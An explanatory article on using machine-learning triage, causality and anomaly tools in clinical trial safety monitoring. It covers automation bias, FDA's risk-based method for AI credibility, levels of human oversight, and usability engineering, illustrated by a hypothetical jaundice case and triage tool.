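# Making machine-learning tools usable by clinical trial teams in safety monitoring

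## Who monitors safety in a clinical trial, and where machine learning enters

A clinical trial gives people a treatment before anyone knows all the harm it can do. Safety monitoring means collecting and assessing evidence of harm while the trial runs, so that someone can treat participants who fall ill, warn the others, or change or stop the trial. This evidence comes from adverse events. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, such as a broken leg, whether or not the treatment caused it. Much of the work is separating events the treatment caused from illnesses and accidents that would have happened anyway.

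Several people share the work of monitoring safety in a clinical trial, and many of them never meet. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a university, runs the trial and is responsible for it. Investigators, the physicians at the hospitals and clinics where the trial takes place, look after the participants. The main international guideline for both is E6(R3), which covers good clinical practice. It comes from ICH, a council in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common requirements. Machine-learning software now does some of the sorting and drafting, and people with quite different training receive its output.

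### One adverse event, from the participant to the regulator

Suppose a woman in a trial of a new arthritis drug develops jaundice three weeks after her first dose and goes into hospital. The trial is blinded, so neither she nor her physician knows whether she has been taking the drug or a placebo.

The site investigator decides on her care, including whether she should keep taking the study tablets. Admission to hospital makes the event "serious" in the regulatory sense, so ICH expects the investigator to report it to the sponsor immediately. The report should include a causality assessment, which judges how likely it is that the trial treatment caused the event. *Safety Management* (Schwarz, 2025), a set of European Medicines Agency workshop slides, lists the reference to that assessment among the points to note in the new version of the ICH guideline. Fairly little evidence is needed to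 suspect the treatment. Under the UK government's guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, a "reasonable possibility" of a causal link means that facts or arguments suggest one. A study nurse may fill in the report form, but the investigator remains responsible for it.

At the sponsor, safety staff enter the report in a database, translate the investigator's words into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary, and check for duplicate entries. They also ask the site for any missing information, such as hepatitis tests or a list of her other medicines. The medical monitor, the sponsor's physician who reviews safety data during the trial, then makes a second assessment of whether the drug caused the event. The monitor also checks whether the reaction was expected by comparing it with those listed in the sponsor's reference document for the drug. An event that is serious, unexpected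 and suspected of being a reaction to the drug is a SUSAR, which the sponsor must report to regulators within a fixed time.

Who makes the final judgment on causality matters for any tool that assesses it. *FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025), a clinical trialist's commentary, states that in the United States the sponsor makes this judgment after considering the investigator's view, and that sponsors may choose which person, group or committee makes these reporting decisions. The decision-maker may therefore be the medical monitor in one company and a safety committee in another.

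A single case of jaundice is weak evidence that a drug harms the liver, but five cases among three hundred participants might be stronger evidence, so FDA's guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) covers the assessment of aggregate data as well as single reports. The sponsor's statistician normally works with data that combine the treatment groups, and can look for a rise in liver events across the whole trial or for sites with outliers, missing values, or measurements that vary less than real patients' do. Comparing sites statistically across a trial's pooled data to find unusual patterns is called central statistical monitoring. The sponsor's trial team, rather than the statistician, usually decides what to do about an odd site, and may query the site or send someone to visit it.

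If the trial has a data monitoring committee, a different statistician, who normally works apart from that team, prepares the committee's reports by treatment group. The committee consists of independent experts who review the accumulating data and recommend whether the trial should continue, change or stop. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) advises these committees not to routinely review every adverse event individually, so they would probably see the woman's jaundice as one more count in the liver row of a table. The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's recommendations. If they cannot agree, CTTI says the sponsor should send its decision and reasons, with the committee's written recommendations, to the regulators and ethics committees, who may then act on their own interpretation of the data.

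When a participant faces an immediate hazard, nobody has to wait for this chain. The investigator may depart from the protocol to remove the hazard, and ICH also requires the sponsor to act promptly.

At least two physicians judge the same event, using different evidence. The investigator has examined the patient, while the medical monitor has only read about similar patients at other sites. Only the committee and its statistician know how the cases divide between drug and placebo. A score attached to the report would therefore add different information for each of them, and a reader who does not know what went into the score cannot tell whether it repeats what they already know.

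### Models, scores and thresholds

A model here is software that uses many internal numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers from past examples. To build a model that recognises urgent reports, engineers might collect ten thousand old reports, each marked "urgent" or "not urgent" by a physician, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the physicians' verdicts as closely as possible. The engineers don't write rules about particular symptoms, such as jaundice, so the trained model reflects the patterns in the old reports and verdicts, including any mistakes.

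CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), the consensus report of an international working group on drug safety, distinguishes the model from the AI system around it, which also includes the user interface and the software that feeds in data. This distinction matters because a sound model will give a wrong answer if a laboratory value arrives in the wrong unit, and the physician sees only the answer.

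A classifier is a model that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories. It usually does this by computing a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher when the input more closely resembles past examples of a category. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the input belongs to that category. Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the software flags a report.

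In a hypothetical month, 200 reports arrive and 10 of them need a physician the same day. With the threshold at 0.8, the tool flags 12 reports, including 7 of the urgent ones. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.4, the tool flags 45 reports and catches 9 urgent ones. It finds two more urgent cases but raises 31 more false alarms, and it still misses one urgent case. The model is the same at both settings, but someone has to choose the threshold and so decide which mistakes the team would rather accept. A medical monitor who has never heard of the threshold does not know that anyone made this decision.

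A large language model is trained on a large body of text and produces new text in response to an instruction, or prompt. Asked to summarise the jaundice case, it returns a paragraph. There is usually no single score to set a threshold on, and the errors take other forms. The summary may omit the paracetamol the patient took the week before, or mention a normal scan that nobody performed. Someone has to check the summary against the source to find either error, because the text can read fluently despite them. Developers also use language models as classifiers by prompting them to return only a category, as CIOMS notes.

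### The tools, and how far each has got

| Tool | What it produces | Who usually acts on it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report triage | A priority for each incoming report | Safety staff, medical monitor | Routine in some organisations, mainly after approval |
| Coding | A proposed standard term for a drug or an event | Safety staff | Routine for drug names in at least one large database |
| Duplicate detection | Pairs of reports that may describe one event | Safety staff | Routine in large post-approval databases |
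| Causality suggestion | A category or probability that the drug caused the event | Medical monitor | Mostly experimental |
| Narrative summary | Draft text about a case | Safety staff, medical monitor | Early use and pilots |
| Site anomaly alert | Sites whose data look unusual | Statistician, trial team | Statistical comparison is established; machine-learning versions have little prospective testing |
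| Laboratory anomaly alert | A participant or trend that needs a look | Investigator, medical monitor | Largely a proposal |

The entries for routine use rest mainly on a list that CIOMS compiled from public descriptions. It includes automated triage at the Swedish Medical Products Agency and at pharmaceutical companies, automated coding of medicines in VigiBase (the World Health Organization's database of adverse event reports), and duplicate detection in VigiBase and the US Food and Drug Administration's equivalent. Nearly all of this concerns medicines already on the market. CIOMS also judged much of the research and development to be experimental, either not deployed or only piloted. The list probably undercounts what companies do, because they may rely largely on vendors' software that nobody has described publicly. CIOMS listed the use of language models to summarise case narratives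 and draft follow-up letters as early explorations, and these entries are the most likely to have changed since 2025.

Much of the machine-learning research on safety in trials themselves is about predicting harm before a trial begins. Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Clinical Trial Risk Assessment*, found 142 studies from 2013 to 2024, of which 55 dealt with safety. Some of the models classify events as serious or non-serious, or sort them into categories of the medical dictionary. But the review defines its safety group as models that start from a drug or compound and predict harm before the trial, and the largest set, 32 studies, predicts toxicity, often to the liver. Such a model may help a sponsor decide which blood tests to schedule, but it doesn't help a safety officer who has just received a report of jaundice.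 Teodoro and colleagues also found few prospective studies, in which a model is tested on new cases as they arrive.

Intended users have been most doubtful about tools that suggest whether a drug caused an adverse event. *Trust but Verify*, an account of AI projects in post-approval safety review at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes reviewers who thought this judgment was hard enough for humans, let alone machines. Their doubt had some basis. Three adjudicators classified reports by how likely it was that the drug had caused the event, and even after analysts reduced the scale to two classes, all three agreed on only 61% of the reports. A model trained on such judgments lacks reliable labels, and its errors are hard to prove. The same reviewers welcomed duplicate detection, where a person can check a proposed match fairly quickly. Ease of checking seems to predict a tool's usefulness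 better than the model's sophistication does, although one agency's experience is not enough to establish that. The protocol of a 2026 review, *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, describes the field as heterogeneous and rapidly evolving.

Site alerts differ because ICH already treats central analysis of accumulating data as an ordinary part of monitoring. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how Barmaz and Ménard used a hierarchical Bayesian model to find sites that probably report too few adverse events. The model estimates each site's reporting rate while drawing on the pattern across all sites. A person reading reports one at a time would not notice that some were missing. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, treats such software as a source of risk alerts within the existing quality system,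 with set thresholds and a route for escalation, and advises against using it as autonomous oversight. Continuous surveillance of laboratory and wearable data between visits is further off. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, also from 2026, presents it mainly as something AI could do.

### Automation bias and usability

A person must act on the output of every tool in the table, so each tool's value depends on what that person does when the output is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong because the tool raised no alert, despite evidence to the contrary. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support.

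A commission error is acting on a wrong output. In the jaundice case, a causality tool might return "unlikely related" because the woman once had gallstones. Her file shows that the scan found no stones and that her liver tests were normal before the first dose. The medical monitor accepts the suggestion anyway, and the sponsor sends no SUSAR report.

An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no alert. Suppose another participant's bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, has doubled at each of the last three visits, but the laboratory changed its units, so the software classifies the values as normal. The medical monitor used to review the full laboratory listing every week, but now she opens only the records of flagged participants and does not see the rise. This error is harder to discover than the other because there is no wrong suggestion on record to question later.

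A safety tool is usable if its users understand the output correctly and then take the correct action. Satisfaction and speed are separate matters. Reviewers at the US agency were slow to accept software that performed adequately, even though they had helped to specify it and had tested its screens. A popular tool that misleads its users is more worrying for a trial. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* studied auditors who check clinical notes, before and after a language model began supplying recommendations. Mean review time fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note, and the auditors' verdicts shifted on several items, including some on which they agreed closely with the model. Both changes are consistent with either better or worse auditing, and only a comparison with correct answers could show which occurred.

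Few experiments have studied trial safety teams directly, so evidence has to be drawn from related fields. Sonography has the same problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, reports that the controlled evidence on automation bias in medical imaging comes from mammography, chest radiography and pathology, with no comparable experiment in sonography. For work with written reports, the closest settings to trial safety monitoring are post-approval drug safety and the audit of clinical notes.

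The mammography experiment is reasonable evidence that medical monitors would show the same bias, but much weaker evidence of how large it would be. The radiologists read images alone, with a simulated tool that was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. A medical monitor works from an incomplete written account, but can telephone the site and may have a colleague who reads the case again, which should help. However, the radiologists' images had a known correct rating, whereas the monitor may never learn whether the drug caused the jaundice, or that the tool was wrong. Post-approval reviewers do similar reading, but their reports come from the public and from clinics, vary in quality, and lack the scheduled laboratory tests, blinding and known number of treated patients that a trial provides.

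## Deciding what the tool may influence and who makes the decision

A medical monitor may never find out that a tool was wrong, so she cannot count on learning from experience when to distrust it. The team therefore has to limit the effect a wrong output can have before anyone uses the tool. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, gives a seven-step method for this. In the early steps, the team writes down the question it wants to answer, the model's part in answering it, how much the answer depends on the model, and what happens if the answer is wrong.

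### The question, the context of use, the influence and the consequence

The question of interest is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. It needs to be precise enough that someone can later check whether the tool got it right, as with "Which of today's reports should the medical monitor read today rather than tomorrow?" "Help with adverse event reports" is too vague to check.

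The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering that question, including whether the team will also use other evidence. FDA's clinical example concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now proposes to use a model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home based on that prediction alone.

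Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence. It is high in this example because there is no other evidence. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, since a participant could have the reaction at home, away from proper treatment. FDA combines the two ratings into "model risk", the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It rates the model risk of this use as high.

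In FDA's other example, from manufacturing, software inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check its fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

FDA tells sponsors to rate consequence from the question alone, considering how severe and how probable the harm would be, regardless of how the team uses the model. Adding a human reviewer can therefore lower the model's influence but not the consequence. This method is weak because a team can get a milder rating by asking a narrower question. For example, a team might give "In what order should we read the reports?" a mild rating, even though reports at the bottom of the list would go unread if staff ran out of time each evening.

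### The other steps, the limits of the draft and its status

The first three steps are writing the question, defining the context of use and rating the risk. In step 4, the sponsor plans how to show that the model is good enough for this use. The plan describes the model, its training data and how the sponsor will test it, in more detail where the risk is higher. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example from a different trial, and every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. If a person works with the model, FDA wants the test to measure how the two perform together, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation".

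In step 5 the sponsor carries out the plan, and in step 6 it reports the results and any departures from the plan. Step 7 is the decision on whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the sponsor can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the proposed use. FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they do the work.

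The draft does not cover drug discovery or tools that only make operations more efficient, such as those for internal workflow or for drafting a submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A vendor would find it hard to defend describing a triage tool as internal workflow if a missed flag could delay the discovery that a drug damages the liver. FDA invites sponsors to ask if they are unsure whether the draft covers their tool. The draft does not settle whether the software counts as a medical device, and it does not address cybersecurity.

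FDA has apparently not finalised the guidance. Its drug centre still called it a draft at the end of June 2026 on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and the US health department's database listed it under FDA's name as a draft in late July. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A final version may be listed under either "artificial intelligence" or "super intelligence", because FDA (2026) now uses the second term in place of the first. The draft is not binding, and a final version could differ. Its main ideas have lasted so far, as "clear context of use" and "risk-based approach" are both among the ten principles that FDA and the European Medicines Agency published in January 2026, which EIN Presswire's *Guiding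 Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* reproduces.

### Rating three uses in a trial

The ratings in the table below are one reasonable application of FDA's method, and a team with different staffing might rate the uses differently. FDA has not rated these uses itself, and its matrix has no sharp lines between low, medium and high. "Deciding first" means a person reads the report and records a judgement before the software displays its output.

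| Use | Question | Consequence | Influence | Model risk | If a person decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a review queue | Which reports should the monitor read today rather than tomorrow? | Medium | Medium | Medium | Influence low, risk low to medium |
| Suggesting causality | Is there a reasonable possibility that the treatment caused the event? | High | Medium to high | High | Influence low, risk medium |
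| Closing reports without human review | Does this report need any further work? | High | High | High | Influence low, risk medium, but the tool no longer closes anything |

The queue gets a medium rating only if someone reads every report by the end of the next working day and staff also use the investigator's marking of serious events. A report placed wrongly in the queue is then delayed by a day. If reports pile up unread, the tool is in effect closing the ones at the bottom, and the team should rate it as a tool that closes reports.

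For causality, the model's influence depends largely on when the monitor sees its suggestion. If "unlikely related" is at the top of the screen when she opens the jaundice case, it can affect how she reads everything below it, even though she also has the investigator's assessment, the laboratory results and her own training. Her judgement is then a weaker check than the vial manufacturer's sample measurements, which do not depend on the software at all. Recording her view before she sees the suggestion restores some independence. The risk remains medium, because a missed reaction is just as dangerous whether the model or the monitor misses it.

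Having the monitor decide before she sees the tool's answer reduces its influence only if her first judgement affects the final one. Suppose she and the tool disagree on 20 of 100 reports, and she then changes her answer to match the tool's on 18 of them. The tool has then determined the outcome of nearly every disputed case, regardless of the statement of use. A team can detect this by keeping both her answers and counting the changes, although the count alone cannot show whether she was right to change. The method also saves her no time, since she reads every report in full. That may be acceptable for judging causality. When the tool is meant to order a queue, reading every report first mostly defeats the purpose, and the team would do better to sort reports by a simple rule and let the tool move some of them up but none down.

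### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The CIOMS report on AI in drug safety uses the same matrix and adds guidance on how closely people should supervise the software. According to Durand (2025), in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, the report covers individual case reports from any source, so it includes trial reports. CIOMS names trial cases as an example of a high-risk context, along with new substances and public health emergencies. It expects an organisation to supervise a new tool heavily and to reduce the checks only as results from routine use justify it. If a tool that detects serious events starts to miss them, for instance, staff might go back to reading every case it has classified as non-serious until they understand why.

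CIOMS takes three modes of oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines and notes that the boundaries between them vary by source. It discusses several ways oversight can fail but does not assign them to particular modes, so the pairing below is an interpretation.

A person in the loop can intervene in every decision. For a causality tool, the medical monitor reads both the source report and the tool's suggestion, and is free to reject the suggestion. This mode fails when the monitor checks only whether the suggestion sounds plausible. CIOMS warns of automation bias and of convincing but false statements in the output of language models, and notes that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. Reviewers may therefore check a tool that is wrong once in 500 reports less carefully than one that is wrong once in 20, because they have almost stopped expecting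 an error.

With a person on the loop, the software runs by itself while somebody monitors its performance, usually by checking a sample of its outputs. The reviewer needs a sound sampling plan, known correct answers for comparison, and a limit at which to step in. Rare errors are a problem here too, because a sample can easily miss them. If a tool closes 2,000 reports in a month, four of them wrongly, a random sample of 100 has roughly an 81% chance of missing all four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check just over half the reports. Sampling suits frequent, minor errors such as a poorly chosen dictionary term. It is poorly suited to catching a single missed liver injury, and the report may be weeks old by the time the reviewer finds the error.

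The person in command decides whether to use the tool, for which tasks, and when people may overrule it. This should be the head of drug safety rather than the person reading reports, because the role requires knowledge of what has gone wrong and the authority to switch the software off. The head of safety may lack that knowledge if managers pass on only average accuracy, and may be unable to switch the software off in practice if the staff who used to do the work by hand have left. CIOMS expects the organisation's business continuity plan to cover its AI tools, but also predicts that automation will shrink the experienced workforce, which would make such a plan harder to carry out.

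One tool can have all three kinds of oversight. CIOMS expects some human involvement in every case, and a documented risk assessment wherever an organisation leaves people out of a process. Legal oversight duties also apply, and they vary between jurisdictions.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

CIOMS acknowledges that human review by itself does not guarantee accurate outputs. Experiments are needed to measure how much review helps, and the result depends on the comparison, since a person with a tool may do better than the same person without it but worse than the tool alone.

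In a made-up example, a tool classifies 90 of 100 reports correctly, and a safety officer working alone gets 80 right. When the officer reviews the tool's classifications, the officer corrects 6 of its 10 errors but also overrules it on 9 reports where it was right, so together they get 87 right. A study that compared this result only with the unaided officer's would report a success, although the officer's changes added more errors than they removed.

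In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to be less accurate than the AI alone. Combinations showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. In safety monitoring, triage and causality assessment are decisions, while drafting a case narrative is closer to creating content.

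This is good evidence against the assumption that a human check always helps, but it does not predict the result in a safety department, because the experiments covered very different tasks and predate current models. Later studies in medicine partly support the finding. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomised 92 physicians to manage written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model less capable than newer ones. Physicians with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as the model alone.

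A better result came from a Swedish trial that divided the work between software and radiologists instead of asking people to approve each output. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) described it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Software scored the mammograms of half of the roughly 106,000 women, sent the highest-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. In this group, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group with the usual two readers and no software, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that a triage tool can help when a person still reads every image, but not whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group used software alone.

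CIOMS found little experience of such studies in drug safety. They would be difficult to run because reviewers differ in skill and experts often disagree about whether a drug caused an event. So nobody can yet say whether the monitor or the model judges causality better alone, which the meta-analysis suggests is what a team most needs to know. Other reasons justify giving a physician the final word, such as her ability to telephone the site and her responsibility for the decision, but they are not evidence that she will catch the tool's errors.

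### A statement of use for a triage tool

The statement below is for the hypothetical triage tool described earlier, with its threshold at 0.4. Safety officers may move a report up the queue but may not remove a flag. Their corrections can therefore add to the monitor's reading, but they cannot cause the team to overlook an urgent report that the tool has flagged.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Report triage classifier, version 2.1, threshold 0.4 |
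| Trial | Blinded trial of an arthritis drug, all sites |
| Question | Which incoming adverse event reports should the medical monitor read today rather than tomorrow? |
| Role | Flags a report and moves it to the top of the monitor's queue |
| Scope | First and follow-up reports in English. Staff sort all other reports by hand |
| Other evidence | The investigator's marking of serious events, which sends a report to the top with or without a flag, and the safety officer's own reading |
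| What the tool may not influence | Whether an event is serious, expected or caused by the treatment; when the reporting deadline starts; whether anyone closes a report. The tool receives no treatment codes |
| Who decides | The safety officer sets the priority and may only raise it. The medical monitor assesses causality from the source report and does not see the score |
| Consequence of a wrong answer | Medium: the monitor reads an urgent report up to one working day late |
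| Model influence | Medium: the flag matters most when the investigator has not marked an urgent event as serious |
| Model risk | Medium, provided the monitor reads every unflagged report by the end of the next working day |
| Evidence so far | 9 of 10 urgent reports flagged (95% confidence interval about 55% to almost 100%) and 36 of 190 others. Ten urgent reports are too few to justify leaving any report unread |
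| Oversight | In the loop: the safety officer reads each report on arrival. On the loop: the safety lead reviews every unflagged urgent report weekly. In command: the head of drug safety can switch the tool off |
| When to stop | The tool misses three or more urgent reports in a month, or unflagged reports remain unread after the next working day |
| Fallback | Staff sort by the investigator's marking, then by time of arrival |
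| When to revise this statement | Any change to the model, threshold, report form, languages or trial protocol |
| Owner | Head of drug safety, who signs and dates each version |

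## Finding out what clinicians, statisticians and engineers each need from the tool

A statement of use describes how people should work with a tool. Whether they follow it depends on how they work now, which its writers may never have observed. Makers of devices such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters study how people work through a procedure called human factors engineering, or usability engineering. They watch people do the task, break it into steps, list the errors a user could make at each step, and rank those errors by the harm they could cause. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the procedure in detail. The international standard for it is IEC 62366-1, which FDA lists among its human factors standards. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision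 mostly brings the definitions closer to the IEC standard and leaves the process largely unchanged.

### When a trial tool is legally a device

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for the advice themselves. European law also counts prediction and monitoring of disease as medical purposes, so a tool may be a device in one place but not the other.

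The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for US ethics committees, distinguishes AI that helps administer a study, for example by transcribing interviews, from AI that is the intervention, which includes tools for clinical decisions. The triage tool seems to be administrative, because it only changes the order in which the sponsor's staff read reports. A laboratory alert that advises an investigator to stop a participant's tablets is probably a device, and the sponsor may need an investigational device exemption, which is FDA's permission to study an unapproved device in people. A causality tool is harder to classify because its output concerns the drug, but a medical monitor who accepts a rating of "probably related" may call the site and recommend stopping treatment. A sponsor with such a tool should ask the regulator early how to classify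 it.

If the tool is not a device, the team can treat the human factors guidance as a model and use whatever parts help. Even for device makers, the guidance is a set of recommendations, although US rules require them to manage risk.

### Watching reviews and breaking them into steps

An observer doing what FDA calls contextual inquiry watches typical users work with an existing product in their usual surroundings, and asks what they were doing and why. If a trial team has no tool yet, the observer can watch its current review process instead. An observer who sits with a safety officer on a Monday, when the weekend's reports have piled up, might see her open the investigator's narrative before the form, keep a paper list of sites that haven't answered her questions, and leave the long reports until the afternoon. A tool that reorders her queue would disrupt all of these habits, which she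 might not think to mention in an interview.

For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, researchers visited five hospital departments and held 11 interviews before an AI tool arrived, then returned and held 23 more once staff were using it. The earlier visits matter because people soon forget how they used to work.

Blinding prevents anyone on the sponsor's trial team from watching the data monitoring committee's statistician at work, since a single table could reveal which group is doing worse. The statistician can instead demonstrate the work on invented data.

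Interviews can uncover what observation misses. FDA notes that people may find it easier to discuss uncomfortable matters alone than in a group. For example, a safety officer may not want to admit in front of the medical monitor that reports wait unread over the weekend. FDA also wants impartial facilitators, which should rule out the engineer who built the tool.

The next stage is task analysis, which breaks the use of a tool into steps. In FDA's example, the user of a blood glucose meter inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. In a safety tool, most of the danger comes from reading, interpreting and deciding, but an engineer's process diagram may stop when the software displays its output. For each step, the team asks what errors users might make, what circumstances could lead to them, what harm could follow,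 and how to prevent the error or limit the harm. The table applies most of these questions to the hypothetical triage tool.

| Step | Possible use error | How it could happen | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer enters a report | Assumes the tool has scored a report in Spanish, which is outside its scope | "No flag" and "not scored" look the same in the queue | Serious: an urgent report waits while dosing continues |
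| Safety officer reads an unflagged report | Skims it, taking the missing flag as clearance | Forty reports on a Monday | Serious: as above |
| Medical monitor works through the queue | Stops after the flagged reports | The screen opens on flagged reports only | Serious: nobody acts on an urgent report for days |
| Medical monitor assesses causality | Takes a low place in the queue as evidence against the drug | She has learned that low reports are usually trivial | Serious: a SUSAR goes unreported |
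| Safety officer raises a report's priority | Gives no reason | The comment field is optional | Minor: engineers cannot learn from the correction |

FDA recommends that a mixed group do this work, for example a clinician who knows the task, a design engineer and a human factors specialist. They can work forwards from each step, as in the table, or backwards from a bad outcome, such as a SUSAR report that misses its deadline. Working backwards is useful for errors that cross departments, because late reports from earlier trials show where the process has failed. Neither method will find every error, and FDA warns that use errors often surprise the analysts, so a team also has to test the finished tool with real users.

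### Ranking the errors by harm

The FDA ranks use errors by the severity of the harm because their probability is very hard to determine. This stops a team from dismissing an error because it seems unlikely. A task is critical if performing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm, and harm includes compromised medical care.

In safety monitoring, however, severity alone does little to distinguish the errors. Almost any slip could lead to a missed liver injury, and four of the five rows in the table are rated serious. A sensible second criterion, though not one of FDA's, is whether a later step would expose the error in time. If the safety officer skims a report, the monitor still reads it by the end of the next working day. But perhaps nobody will look at a case again after the monitor wrongly decides that the drug was not the cause, so the team should deal with that error first.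 FDA considers design changes usually more effective than warnings or more training, since training depends on memory.

The finished list is what device makers call a use-related risk analysis. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on guidance that took effect on 1 August, describes it as a living document that covers all user tasks and marks the critical ones. A trial team should reopen its list whenever the model changes, even if the screen stays the same, because reviewers may check less carefully as errors become rarer. One of FDA's examples is therefore a poor model for trial teams. In it, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but changes nothing on the screen, and FDA expects only a short statement that the change does not affect human factors. This may be reasonable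 for deciding how much paperwork to submit.

### How three professions read "risk 0.8"

Suppose an early version of the triage screen shows "Risk: 0.8" beside the report of the woman with jaundice. The interpretations below are what one would expect from each profession's training, not results from an experiment with trial teams.

A score of 0.8 measures only how closely a report resembles old ones that a physician marked urgent. A report can be urgent because a deadline is near, even if the patient has recovered. A clinician is likely to read the score as this patient's chance of harm, because clinicians use "risk" that way when they talk about a patient. She may telephone the site to stop the tablets, or may relax when the next report scores 0.3. She should be able to tell what the tool used that she has not already read, and what in the source report would make her disagree with the tool.

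A statistician will probably take 0.8 as an estimate and ask which reports and trials it is based on and how precise it is. These are the right questions, but the statistician may assume too readily that the score is a probability. In the hypothetical month described earlier, 12 reports scored 0.8 or more and 7 of them were urgent (58%, 95% confidence interval about 28% to 85%). Anyone who added up the scores to forecast the monitor's workload would have expected at least nine or ten urgent reports. A second mistake is to apply performance figures from the test data to this trial. CIOMS warns that developers often add extra positive cases to a test set when real ones are rare, which makes the share of correct flags look higher than it will be in use. The statistician therefore needs to know whether the reports behind the figures resemble those this trial will produce.

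To an engineer, 0.8 is a ranking score, which places a report above one with 0.7 and below one with 0.9. But the values matter as well as the order. Suppose a retrained version keeps the reports in the same order but lowers scores of 0.8 to 0.6 and scores of 0.5 to 0.35. The engineer's ranking tests show no change, but a clinician who reads the scores as chances of harm thinks the patients have become safer, and some reports that used to be flagged now fall below the threshold of 0.4. The engineer should be able to say how the score will change what staff do.

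A team can quickly test whether its own members read the screen in these ways. For *It's still 100% on me* (2026), researchers asked physicians to imagine choosing drug doses in a large hospital, showed them a picture of an AI tool, and had them think aloud, with minimal prompting, about whether and how they would act on it. A team could show a screen reading "Risk: 0.8" to three colleagues in separate rooms in perhaps an hour. If they describe three different next actions, the label has failed, even if the model is accurate.

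### What users ask before they rely on a tool

Interview studies of medical monitors and trial safety officers are hard to find. The closest source is *Trust but Verify*, which reports lessons from FDA's own projects rather than interviews. Its main design recommendation is that safety reviewers and developers stay in continuous contact, partly because reviewers need to believe that the developers understand how complicated case assessment is. Most of the other evidence comes from hospital staff, who see their patients in person, so it is a better guide to what trial staff will ask than to how strongly they will feel about it.

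Clinicians in acute care wanted to understand how a tool reaches its output. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* combined a survey with interviews and found that 79% agreed that this understanding increases trust (95% confidence interval 67% to 88%), while only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate (35% to 60%). The width of these intervals suggests only about sixty respondents. The result is about trust rather than appropriate reliance, and an explanation that makes people trust a tool more may also make them accept more of its errors.

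The same clinicians wanted to be able to overrule the tool. The triage tool's statement of use allows this only in part, since safety officers may not remove a flag. Someone should explain the reason to them before the trial and give them a place to record their disagreement. Otherwise they may work around the rule, for example by telling the monitor informally which flags to ignore.

Health professionals' concerns about AI differ by profession. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports 22 interviews in which physicians spoke most about responsibility for the diagnosis, autonomy and legal liability, while pharmacists spoke more about doses, drug interactions and patients on many medicines. Across the groups, trust depended on accuracy, testing in the local setting, the institution's endorsement and knowing who would be accountable. The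 review *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* summarises a study in which 17 US nurses wanted to know why a machine-learning tool would improve their practice at all. Another study in the review, with 26 participants in the United Kingdom, covered how organisations should handle incidents that involve AI.

For the triage tool, these concerns become questions that the team should answer in writing before anyone uses it:

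- What does the tool do better than sorting by the investigator's marking of serious events?
- Which information does it use, and which reports can it not score?
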